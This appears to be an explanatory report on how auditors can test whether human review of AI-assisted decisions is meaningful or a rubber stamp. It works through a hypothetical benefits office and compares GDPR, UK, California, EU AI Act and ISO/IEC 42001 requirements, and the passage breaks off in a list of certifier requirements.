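# Auditing human oversight of AI-assisted decisions across many people and tools

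## What makes human review of an AI-assisted decision real

An AI-assisted decision is one that a human formally makes about a person or case after software has scored, ranked, summarised or recommended something. Benefits offices, employers, lenders and hospitals make decisions this way. Many laws and company policies rely on the human to guard against the software's mistakes. EU and UK data protection law also sets special rules for solely automated decisions, which are those without meaningful human involvement, even if a person clicked to confirm them. Auditors, regulators and courts therefore need ways to establish whether the human reviewed anything.

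Review is meaningful when the reviewer considers the case and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. In nominal review, also called rubber-stamping, a person records an approval without considering the case. Both usually leave the same record, a name and a timestamp. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently.

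Organisations can be mistaken about whether their human review is real. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to over 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. Most had thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common this is among employers in general. But it suggests that an organisation's own description of its process is weak evidence that the review is real. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that writers and vendors use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety without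 evidence that the human has any effect.

### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year. A supplier's tool scores each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. A language model (software that generates text) summarises the claimant's file. A caseworker then decides the claim, and a supervisor signs off on the decision. These people and tools, in order, make up the decision chain. The supplier is the tool's provider, and the office is its deployer. The tool's recommendation is wrong in 5% of claims, or 500 a year.

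If the caseworkers read every file, correct 400 of the wrong recommendations and leave all the right ones alone, the office's log shows 400 changes and 9,600 approvals. If they click "approve" all year without reading, it shows 10,000 approvals. The totals differ, but a single approval looks the same in the log whether or not the caseworker read the file. Even without reading, the caseworkers decide 9,500 claims correctly, because the tool's recommendations on those claims were right.

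### The conditions for meaningful review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, and the person can perform that action, knows that it is needed and wants to take it. They call these requirements causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For someone who reviews individual claims, this means meeting six practical conditions: authority, competence, information, time, independence and actual consideration.

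Authority is the power to change the outcome while the change still matters. If the supervisor routinely restores the tool's recommendation after the caseworker overrides it, the override button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Paperwork can also discourage overrides, though less strongly. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a written report, a caseworker who doubts the recommendation but cannot fully explain why may let it stand. On timing, the ICO's draft guidance,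 as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, calls for review before the organisation applies the decision to the person. If the office posts refusal letters overnight and the supervisor signs on Fridays, the signature comes too late for that week's claimants.

A competent caseworker knows the benefit rules and where the tool tends to go wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software security, sets a demanding test that also suits benefits work. Reviewers must be able to do the task unaided and keep that ability current through scheduled practice without the tool. Someone who joined the benefits office after it bought the tool may never have decided a claim without it. Experienced staff can also fall behind. Earlier training may become obsolete when a supplier changes the system's logic (EDPS, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*,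 2026).

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant facts are available, whether the reviewer notices them, and whether the reviewer interprets them correctly. A review can fail at any of these points. Suppose a claim file contains a doctor's letter that changes the claimant's entitlement, but the language model leaves the letter out of its summary. The letter is still in the file, but nothing on the caseworker's screen gives a reason to look for it. A caseworker who opens the file may miss the letter among forty other pages, or may read it without seeing that it matters. The supervisor has the same summary and a decision based on it, so both can work diligently from what they have and still refuse a valid claim.

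Whether reviewers have enough time can partly be calculated. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, 10,000 claims a year need about 3,300 hours of caseworkers' time. An office that budgets 1,000 hours allows six minutes a claim, which is too little for a proper reading whatever the procedure or training. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

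Such an overload can occur without a visible backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes reviewers who keep approving submissions and reporting throughput as before, so the institution appears to work normally. Some pass or reject submissions in batches. Others rely on signals such as the applicant's reputation or who represents them. In the benefits office, that might mean approving claims from a well-known advice charity without checking them and trusting the tool on the rest.

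Reviewers need to be independent of both the tool's answer and the organisation's interests. A high risk score at the top of the screen can compromise the first kind of independence before the caseworker reads the file. The score acts as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever fits it, as Sterz and colleagues explain with the example of a judge who sees a reoffending score. One known remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this alongside a less common measure, requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. People tend to accept a system less when it makes them think first, so staff may resist having to record their judgement first.

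Organisational pressure is harder to remove through design. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, and according to the EDPS they had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. Many processed the notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A benefits supervisor whose appraisal depends on the number of claims cleared has the same reason to sign off quickly.

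Unlike the other five conditions, actual consideration can't be arranged in advance. Authority, competence, information, time and independence are features of a job that an office can set up beforehand, but the reviewer has to consider each claim individually, 10,000 times a year. Because this happens mostly in the reviewer's head, an outsider has to infer it from traces, such as which documents the caseworker opened or whether the case note mentions a fact about the claimant that the summary left out.

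### Automation bias

The best-known threat to consideration is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, such as a caseworker refusing a valid claim because the tool recommended it, and errors of omission, such as a caseworker overlooking a missing proof of address because the tool didn't flag it.

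The bias gets worse as tools become more accurate. At a 5% error rate, the caseworker sees 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so most checks find nothing. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to move their attention to other tasks, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". If the supplier cut the error rate to 1%, the office would have 100 wrong recommendations a year instead of 500, but its caseworkers would have even less reason to expect one.

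Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI suggestion was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Fluent writing may also contribute to ceremonial sign-off, which would matter for the office's file summaries. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, lists both fluent output and overload as causes. The evidence on fluency is thin, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the effect as plausible but identified no study that tested it directly.

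A caseworker with automation bias may read the whole file and still arrive at the tool's answer because the score influenced which details they noticed. This caseworker has considered the case, though badly, and is not rubber-stamping. The EDPS, by contrast, calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and holds that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Under either definition, an auditor needs to establish separately whether someone considered the case and whether doing so improved the decision, because a reviewer who reads the file may still miss an error or contribute nothing.

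### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

The phrase "human in the loop" also covers two roles that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish by cause and effect. A human is constitutive of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The two roles are adjacent on an older scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Level 6 is just one step closer to autonomy on that scale, but Baum and Laux consider the human's role there to be different in kind.

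The caseworker and the supervisor are both gates, because the office pays a claim only after both click to approve it. If the office instead let low-risk claims go through after 48 hours unless a caseworker stopped them, the caseworker would be a switch for those claims.

Baum and Laux describe oversight as a corrective role with extra requirements. The overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to step in, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. A caseworker who approves 10,000 claims without judgement takes part in every decision, because no claim is paid without that approval. But the caseworker oversees none of them, because a script that clicked "approve" would produce the same 500 errors.

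One person can hold both roles, as the benefits office probably expects of its caseworkers, who must keep claims moving and watch for the tool's mistakes. Baum and Laux warn that combining the roles invites conflicts of interest and automation bias. One remedy they propose is adding a structurally independent overseer at another level, such as a quality officer who studies refusal patterns each month and can suspend the tool. This officer can improve future decisions, but a claimant whom the office has already wrongly refused will be helped only if somebody reopens the claim.

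Their scheme is conceptual, and its line between participant and overseer can seem too sharp for an office where a caseworker reads every file and corrects 400 errors. They would answer that this caseworker fills both roles well. An auditor can use a process diagram to check whether a decision needs a human click, but not to judge how much the human review adds.

### Criteria and evidence

An audit compares what an organisation does with a stated standard, called a criterion. Evidence is information that bears on whether the organisation meets that criterion. A criterion must be precise enough for an auditor to test, such as "Before refusing a claim, the caseworker opens the original documents and records a reason specific to that claimant". "Caseworkers review claims properly" is too vague.

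Published lists help turn conditions into criteria. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* pairs each of its conditions for effective review with an indicator. For time, the indicator is the median review time against the time available, and for information, it is an audit of decision records for missing fields. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a fixed sampling rate for decision logs. Its example rate is 10%, which would be 1,000 claims a year in the benefits office. The EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance test.

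Auditors also ask two separate questions about any control, which is a step meant to prevent or catch errors. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if competent people carried it out as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether people actually carried it out over a given period and it worked. Suppose the office's procedure tells caseworkers to read the summary and sign. If they do so all year and nobody sees the doctor's letter that the language model left out, the design is at fault. Now suppose the procedure tells them to open the original documents, but the team quietly stops doing so when a backlog builds up in March. An auditor who read the procedure in February would have been right to call the design sound, but the procedure could not show whether the team would still be following it in the spring.

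Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions.

| Evidence | Example in the benefits office | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and certificates | The written review procedure; an outside body's certificate | Whether the office has designed a workable review |
| Sampled files | 100 decided claims with their case notes | Whether reviewers followed the procedure in those claims |
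| Time and workload records | Minutes spent in each file; claims per caseworker per day | Whether a proper reading was possible |
| Override rates | The share of all claims in which caseworkers depart from the recommendation | How often reviewers disagree with the tool |
| Planted errors and experiments | Test claims with a known wrong recommendation | Whether reviewers catch mistakes |
| Case records | Appeals, complaints and inquiry reports | How review broke down in a particular case |
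| End-to-end traces | The path of one claim from score to letter | Which person or tool settled the outcome |
| Court disclosure | Internal emails, logs and sworn testimony | What the office knew and did |

The weight of evidence depends partly on when it was created. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that American courts judge a government agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and are suspicious of new reasons offered later. An auditor has similar reason to give more weight to a note the caseworker typed before the refusal went out than to an explanation given in an interview six months later.

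Auditors need to read the cases behind the numbers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates, the reasons for corrections and the time reviewers spend, but cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight. If the office's caseworkers changed 1,500 recommendations in a year, at least 1,000 of those changes would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

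## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Auditors can take many of their criteria for human review from the law. Under data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California, the main test is whether a human took a real part in a particular decision. Under the EU's AI Act, it is whether people can effectively oversee the system behind the decisions. An organisation can pass either test and fail the other, and each requires different evidence.

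### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions about a person only if they are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, so in the benefits office the argument would be about whether the decision was solely automated.

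European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This intervention is a remedy after an automated decision. It doesn't make the original decision a human one, so Article 22 would still apply to the benefits office even if it had a good appeals desk.

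Article 22 does not specify how much human involvement is enough. EU data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and organisations cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes both passages in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, according to the guidelines.

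On this reading, if caseworkers click "approve" all year without opening a file, all 10,000 decisions are solely automated, even though each has a human's name on it. If they stop reading only during the March backlog, about 830 are. The office would then have carried out a restricted activity for a month without anyone choosing to, and probably without anyone knowing which claimants were affected. Its supplier may also have duties, because under the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself be the automated decision if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it.

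The Dutch authority recently fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. According to the French regulator's notice, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to decide whether a token human review would satisfy the law. Uber has appealed and, in a news report carried by Euronext, says that it never automated permanent deactivations.

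The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Negotiations continued at least until late May, when the Council's presidency circulated a revised text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). In October 2026, Rijo still described the original article as the law in force.

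### The Dutch authority's questions

For an auditor, the most practical reading of Article 22 is the Dutch data protection authority's final guidance on meaningful human intervention, published on 23 July 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guidance gives examples and questions for each of four groups: human factors, technology and design, process, and governance.

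The human group covers the factors that reviewers consider, their discretion and their competence. In its March 2025 consultation draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether they need information beyond the algorithm's data. A misplaced comma can cause an algorithm to flag an ordinary amount as fraud, when a person would quickly recognise the typing error. An address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. One of the draft's questions is whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. In the benefits office, a caseworker who sees only a score and a generated summary has less information than the algorithm.

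Discretion is harder to audit. The draft describes an interviewer who believes a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but begins to doubt this because an algorithm scored the applicant's cover letter 9. The interviewer's judgement may be sound but hard to put into words, whereas the score looks precise. Auditors want to see specific reasons on file, but if the benefits office accepts only reasons that look as exact as the tool's score, its caseworkers may stop using the judgement that the law calls for.

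The technology and design group covers automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust a system even when it is right. It also covers the interface, routine, and the amount, context and order of the data on screen. Process covers timing, workload, authority and support, and governance covers implementation, training, testing and monitoring. For the benefits office, these raise questions such as whether the score appears before the documents, how many claims a caseworker has to clear in a day, and whether anybody tests the review after the first month.

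The draft states that it is not a checklist and that not every question suits every process. It also warns against focusing only on human review, because a decision can be unethical however carefully a human reviews it. There is no pass mark, so an office with a poor answer to one question has not necessarily broken Article 22. But an office with poor answers on information, workload and authority will struggle to argue that its human review was more than a formality.

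### The UK test

The UK replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The requirement that involvement be meaningful came from EU regulators' guidelines and is now in the UK legislation. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis or prediction of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

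The reform changed the consequences of failing the test more than the test itself. The ICO, quoted on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, describes it as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now take significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. The old restriction largely survives for sensitive information, such as health data. If the benefits office bases disability decisions partly on doctors' letters, it can automate them only with explicit consent, or under a narrow contractual or legal condition tied to a substantial public interest. If human review of one of those claims fails the test, the decision could be unlawful, whereas for other claims the office would owe the claimant the safeguards.

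The ICO interprets the test in draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a human should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
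- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If the benefits office checked 1,000 claims and let the other 9,000 through, those 9,000 decisions would be solely automated because no human reviewed them. Checking a 10% sample, as in the EDPS checklist, can be a good way to supervise caseworkers, but it can't replace them. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement in the decision.

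In the draft, the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Organisations must ensure that human involvement is active and comes before they apply the decision. They should keep a record of how the human was involved. An office without such a record may therefore have complied with the law, but it will find this hard to prove.

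Some of the draft's examples require little of the reviewer. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement without mentioning how long the manager looked at the data or whether they asked why the employee was late. The Dutch authority sets a more demanding standard in a similar example, where the reviewer notices that a warehouse worker who clocked in late had a dentist's appointment.

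The criteria also describe a single human, so it is unclear how they apply when a decision passes through several people. Suppose a caseworker reads the whole file but cannot depart from the recommendation, while the supervisor can depart from it but sees only the summary. Together they have the information and the authority, but neither meets all five criteria, and none of the draft's examples of human involvement splits the criteria between two people. A cautious auditor would look for at least one person who meets all five.

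Before applying any of this, the auditor has to identify the decision. *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's draft, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The sorting is itself an automated decision if no human is meaningfully involved in it, even though doctors see the patients later. The benefits office might use its tool's score to send some claims to a fraud queue, where they wait for weeks. A caseworker who later reviews a claim carefully would have had no part in the decision to put it in the queue. The ICO also says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is usually outside the rules. A summary of a claim file may not be a decision either, but it can prevent the caseworker from considering the relevant data.

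The guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and on 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November the regulator still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in a report on advertising, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code of practice is to follow, and the regulator will take it into account when enforcing the law. For now, an auditor can treat Article 22A as binding and the five criteria as a strong indication of how the regulator will interpret it.

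### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

The rules define human involvement in three parts: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This definition is shorter than the ICO's list and easier to turn into audit questions, since each part needs its own evidence: training records for interpretation, file activity for analysis, and some sign that reviewers can change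 outcomes in practice for authority. The rules bind businesses and not government agencies, so they would not cover a public benefits office in California.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk category includes tools that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so it would normally cover the benefits office's scoring tool.

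Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor how it operates, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement is weak, because awareness may offer little protection to someone with 100 claims to clear.

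Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to use the tool according to the provider's instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act divides responsibility along the supply chain. When a caseworker can't interpret a score, the fault lies first with the provider if it never explained the score, but with the office if it never gave its staff the manual containing the explanation.

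Neither article requires a human to consider every ordinary decision, but Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. According to the Act's introductory text, it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. Two log entries could come from two careful comparisons, two quick clicks, or one comparison and a second person who trusted the first, much as the benefits supervisor might trust the caseworker.

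None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits eligibility. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as lifts. Systems in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that bought its tool in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could therefore have until August 2030.

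The amendments also weakened a general duty that affects reviewers' competence. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they can do so without showing that anyone learned enough.

### Judging a decision and judging a system

Suppose the benefits office's tool shows the reasons for each score and the types of claim on which it tends to fail. Caseworkers are well trained and can override or suspend it. During a backlog in March, they approve everything without reading it. The supplier has met Article 14, because people could have overseen the system effectively. But the March decisions are solely automated under Article 22, because nobody considered the claims. The office may also have a problem under Article 26 if it didn't give staff the support they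 needed to do their job.

Suppose the tool displays only "pay" or "refuse". The supplier provides no information about the tool's errors, and nobody in the office can switch it off. The caseworkers distrust it, so they open the original documents and decide every claim themselves. Humans make these decisions, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The tool still fails Article 14, because its users cannot interpret its output or tell when it is going wrong.

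An auditor testing the first office against Article 14 would read the supplier's design documents, try the override button, and find nothing wrong. To learn what happened in March, the auditor would need evidence about individual claims. In the second office, that kind of evidence would look reassuring even though the tool was impossible to oversee.

The table compares the tests by the conditions for meaningful review.

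| Element | GDPR Article 22, EU guidelines | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens guidance | UK Article 22A, ICO draft | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Each decision | Each decision and the process around it | Each decision | The system and the deployer's arrangements | How a business uses the output in a decision |
| Authority | Can change the decision | A topic under process | Has discretion and authority to alter it | Can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | Can make or change the decision |
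| Competence | Competent to change the decision | A topic under human factors and governance | Understands the logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Has the necessary competence and training | Can interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | Room to go beyond the algorithm's data | Relevant data and factors | Can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The output and other relevant information |
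| Time | Not specified | Timing and workload | Before the decision takes effect; no minimum duration | "Necessary support" | Not specified |
| Independence | Not specified | Automation bias, order of data, organisational interests | Not among the five criteria | Can remain aware of automation bias | Not specified |
| Actual consideration | More than a token gesture | Attention to individual circumstances | Required for every decision | Not required for each decision, except biometric matches | Must review and analyse |

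The tests are most similar on authority and competence, which an organisation can demonstrate with job descriptions and training records. They are vaguest on time and independence. None sets a minimum time per case or a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the system, so an auditor who wants a numerical threshold has to choose and defend one.

### The incentive to claim a human reviewer

Under data protection law, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the special rules for automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to claim such involvement. Many classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support", according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. Only 1% of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and the ICO infers that many systems retain some human involvement.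 However, its findings on recruitment suggest that some businesses were mistaken about their systems.

Survey answers cannot show which explanation is right. In government research cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, but "checking" could mean anything from reading a file to glancing at a score.

Properly reviewing 10,000 claims would take the benefits office about 3,300 hours a year. If the office instead admitted that its decisions were automated, and 600 claimants asked for human intervention, reconsidering their claims at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours, plus the time needed to send notices and handle challenges. If it claimed human review but its caseworkers spent only ten seconds clicking through each claim, the work would take about 28 hours, the least of the three options as long as nobody checked.

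The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objects to a law that works this way. In comments on the ICO's draft, EPIC (2026) called the scope a "massive loophole" because a human could press a button while the software made all the meaningful decisions. This reading of the draft is too harsh, because the ICO's criteria exclude someone who only presses a button, so the safeguards would still apply to that decision.

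The objection is stronger as a point about enforcement. The organisation itself is the first to judge whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved. If it wrongly decides that they are, it won't tell claimants that their decision was automated, and claimants who don't know this are unlikely to invoke the safeguards. A trained caseworker who looks at each file but almost always defers to the score is a harder case than a reviewer who just presses a button. The draft gives an auditor little help in deciding when such deference becomes a token gesture.

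Lawmakers could close the gap by extending the safeguards to decisions that rely heavily on software, even when a human takes part. An earlier draft of California's rules covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that provision before adopting the rules. One reason for a narrower scope is that it encourages real review. If the benefits office owed claimants the same notices and rights either way, it would have less reason to spend 3,300 hours reading files. Decisions with real human involvement also remain subject to the rest of data protection law, including its rules on fairness and accuracy.

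The UK's move from prohibiting automated decisions to requiring safeguards is another argument for being honest about automation, because it makes honesty easier. An organisation that admits to automating a decision no longer needs to fit one of the old exceptions, provided the decision doesn't use sensitive data. The ICO adds that automation can make decisions quicker and more consistent, using criteria that the organisation can audit and improve.

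EPIC disputes that these systems deliver such benefits once organisations count the cost of reviewing and correcting their mistakes. It also doubts that a right of challenge is as useful as regulators suppose. A person who contests a refusal has to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, possibly without housing or food. A job applicant may win a challenge after the employer has hired someone else. These problems weaken the case for relying on safeguards after the decision. They also make it more important that an organisation's claim to human review is accurate, because for many people the reviewer is the only protection that comes in time.

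## What policies, standards and certificates can show

An auditor at the benefits office will probably first see an AI policy, a written review procedure, training records and perhaps a certificate. The policy and procedure mainly help the auditor judge design effectiveness. The certificate shows that an outside body examined and approved the office's management system, meaning its policies, roles, processes and checks for AI, but that body may have looked at very few decisions about claimants.

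### How a management-system standard works

A product standard for ladders sets the weight a ladder must hold, while a management-system standard sets requirements for the company that makes the ladders. The company must set objectives, identify what could go wrong, make people responsible for preventing it, check whether they succeeded and correct what failed. It chooses most of the objectives itself, so two companies can hold the same certificate while aiming for very different levels of quality.

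*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, applies this method to AI. It was published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for any organisation that provides or uses AI systems, so the benefits office and its supplier could both adopt it. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved it as a European standard without changing the text, but this doesn't make it a route to compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act gives a presumption of conformity only to those who follow harmonised standards, which European bodies are still developing for high-risk systems.

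ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", so whether oversight counts as effective depends on what the organization planned. The standard allows a benefits office to plan only for a caseworker to approve every decision, in which case caseworkers fully achieve the planned result by clicking "approve" 10,000 times a year. It also allows the office to plan for caseworkers to catch 80% of the tool's wrong recommendations. If there are 500 of these, caseworkers have to catch 400, and the office needs a way to count the ones they missed.

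### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

To get a certificate, an organisation has to meet all the requirements in the standard's main clauses. It has more choice about Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls in nine groups, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The organisation compares its own controls with the list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and the reasons for including or excluding each one.

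The clause on roles requires top management to assign responsibilities and tell people about them. Someone must be responsible for making the management system conform to the standard, and someone must report to top management on how it performs. The benefits office could meet this requirement with an organisation chart and two job descriptions, but these documents would not show whether a supervisor routinely restores the tool's recommendation after a caseworker overrides it.

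Davies explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that the competence clause requires organisations to make sure people have the skills they need and to keep evidence of this. The office decides what skills a caseworker needs. If it decides that a half-day course about the tool is enough, a complete attendance list is good evidence that the office meets the clause, but weak evidence that anyone can spot a wrong recommendation.

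The clauses on risk bear more directly on human review. The office must assess how likely each risk is and how it would affect people, choose controls, and have managers approve the plan and the remaining risk. It must also plan how to evaluate whether its actions are effective. Suppose it records that file summaries sometimes leave out documents, names caseworker review as the control, and accepts the remaining risk. An auditor can ask how the office knows that caseworkers notice the omissions. This is probably the most useful question about human review that an auditor can base on the standard, though the office still chooses the method of evaluation.

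To catch problems between external audits, the office must run a programme of internal audits, and its managers must periodically review whether the system works. But Davies, who calls the standard "light on detail", points out that it lets organisations decide what they monitor and measure. If an office measures only how many claims it clears, its managers will review a figure that improves when caseworkers stop reading the claims.

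No control title in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions human oversight, which comes under other headings. NIST, the US standards agency, matched the final draft of the standard with its own AI risk framework. One item in that framework is that organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. NIST matched this item with one provision on design and development processes and two on documents, which cover technical documentation and information for users.

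The table lists the parts of the standard most relevant to human review. The office could exclude an Annex A control if it gave a good enough reason.

| Provision | What the benefits office must have | What stays open about any one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Roles (clause 5.3, control A.3.2) | People with assigned responsibilities | Whether the caseworker could really change the outcome |
| Competence (clause 7.2) | Staff with the skills the office decided on, and evidence of them | Whether the caseworker saw what mattered in the file |
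| Risk assessment and treatment (clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3) | A documented process, chosen controls and managers' approval of the remaining risk | Whether the control worked on this claim |
| Internal audit (clause 9.2) | A programme for auditing the management system | Whether an internal auditor ever examined a claim like it |
| Management review (clause 9.3) | Periodic reviews by senior managers | Almost everything, since managers mostly see totals |
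| Event logs (control A.6.2.8) | Logs of what the system did | Whether the person behind an approval had read the file |
| Responsible use (controls A.9.2 to A.9.4) | Objectives and processes for using the tool responsibly and as intended | Whether the caseworker followed them |
| Suppliers (controls A.10.2 and A.10.3) | An agreed division of responsibilities with the supplier | Which of the two caused an error |

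### How an organisation earns a certificate

An organisation hires a certification body to audit its management system. Davies advises choosing one that is registered with the national accreditation body, which checks the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that contains the general rules for certifiers, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents, confirm what the certificate will cover and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and a sample of records to check whether the organisation has put the system into practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

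The rules specific to AI came in July 2025, with ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006. An auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
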